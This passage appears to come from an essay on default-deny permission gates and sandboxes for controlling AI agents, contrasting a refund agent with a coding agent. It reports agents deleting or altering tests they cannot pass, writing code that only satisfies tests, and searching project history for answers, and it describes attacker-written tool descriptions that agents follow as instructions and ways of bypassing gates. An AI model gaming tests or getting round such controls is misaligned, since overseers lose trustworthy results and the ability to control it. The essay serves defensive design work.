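None of this refutes the case for a gate, because a gate can check each call as the agent makes it, without predicting what the agent will do. Under default deny, the gate refuses any call that isn't in the table, including calls nobody thought of.

The guarantee is equally strong for any source of calls, because Sankar and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on training, intentions or the use of a language model. It would hold for a program that proposed calls at random or one that an attacker controlled completely. Even an agent that is very good at finding new sequences won't find one that contains a payment before approval.

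If the designer leaves a useful action off a list of permitted actions, an agent or a customer runs into a refusal, and someone can add the missing entry. If a harmful action is missing from a list of forbidden actions, the agent can take it, possibly without anyone noticing. An incomplete list of permitted actions therefore reduces usefulness before it reduces safety. LEANGUARD, for example, blocked many harmless tasks because the agents had no permission to change data.

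Rules that state only the essential requirements refuse fewer useful sequences. For example, a rule might require only an identity check and an approval before payment. This rule accepts LVPAR, which the refund table refuses, along with useful sequences that nobody has thought of. Default deny then applies to unknown tools, and the agent can otherwise combine known tools freely.

This reply assumes that inaction is safe. That is usually true for payments, which can wait for a person. But when an agent's work includes preventing harm, an incomplete list can be unsafe. If the agent notices that someone has taken over a customer's account, but the shop has forgotten to list the tool that locks it, the gate refuses the call and the theft continues.

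### Where default deny no longer helps

Default deny blocks actions that are missing from the list, but not actions that the gate wrongly matches to a listed one. Broad tools make this error routine. Once the shop has permitted the shell, the gate allows even shell commands that nobody foresaw. Refusals make the agent less useful, so a developer who is tired of them is more likely to permit a broad tool, since adding one can end them all. The list would then look more complete than before, although the gate would control far less.

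The gate can also permit the wrong actions when a narrow tool is mislabeled. If the shop labels a tool "read the customer's record", but the tool also emails the customer that someone has opened the record, the gate would permit that email wherever reading is allowed. An attacker can exploit such errors. Li and colleagues describe reviewers who approve a tool by reading its description, which the agent later follows as instructions. If the attacker wrote that description, the shop has based its label on the attacker's claims.

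They also prove that if a safe tool and a leaking one look the same in the evidence available before the run, a sound review can't exempt either from run-time checks. In the mail example, the code is the same for both sets of instructions, so if the review covers only the code, every message still has to be checked.

Some labels are hard to assign because they depend on the agent's purpose. Programmers routinely use a command to look through a project's full history, but that command can also reveal a later version that contains the answer. Gui counts running it as honest work when the agent isn't specifically looking for that version. A gate can check only the command, not the purpose, so refusing the command obstructs ordinary work and permitting it may help the agent cheat.

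Actions that bypass the gate escape default deny altogether, whether the agent uses a stolen key or a connection that the developer forgot.

### A refund agent and a coding agent

How much these failures matter depends on the job. A refund agent that follows a fixed procedure has a handful of actions, and their arguments contain most of the important facts. A coding agent needs a shell and spends most of its time on steps that nobody could have planned.

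| | Refund agent | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical actions | Verify, look up, propose, pay | Edit files, run commands and tests |
| What the gate can learn from a call | The order, the amount and the recipient | A command whose effect depends on other files |
| Useful steps that nobody foresaw | A few | Most of the work |
| Effect of a missing permission | A customer waits for a person | The agent can't investigate the fault |
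| Requirement that the events don't show | Every message is true | The agent worked out the solution itself |

The shop can list nearly every refund agent action that matters. The remaining risks are mainly in the agent's messages and in how it obtains approvals.

A list of permitted commands would control the coding agent poorly. The developer can instead confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment where commands can't do lasting damage, and apply the state machine to whatever leaves the sandbox. Suppose the agent has to fix a bug in a program, and the fix takes effect only when someone merges it into the main version. Let E be any command run in the sandbox, T a successful run of the official tests outside it, H a person's approval and M the merge.

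| State | E | T | H | M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| editing | editing | tested | | |
| tested | editing | | approved | |
| approved | editing | | | merged |
| merged (final) | | | | |

The agent can run thousands of different commands, and by design the machine treats them all as E. Any further command cancels the test results and the approval, since it may have changed the program. The merge can therefore contain only the exact version that passed the tests and a person approved.

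The single event E is harmless here only because the sandbox limits what a command can reach. Gui's experiment supports this division of labour. The agents had no network access and could not change any files, and he had removed all later versions from the project's history. The agents' searches failed, although he hadn't listed the commands they would try. He warns that on a programmer's own computer, the same commands could reach private files, other projects and passwords. Because his agents could only read, the experiment doesn't show how well a sandbox contains an agent that can also write and run its own programs.

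The tests have to run outside the sandbox because agents sometimes change or delete tests they can't pass. But an agent can also write code that handles only the cases in the tests, and then T occurs even though the fault remains. The machine still requires a person's approval before the merge, and that person has to notice the fault.
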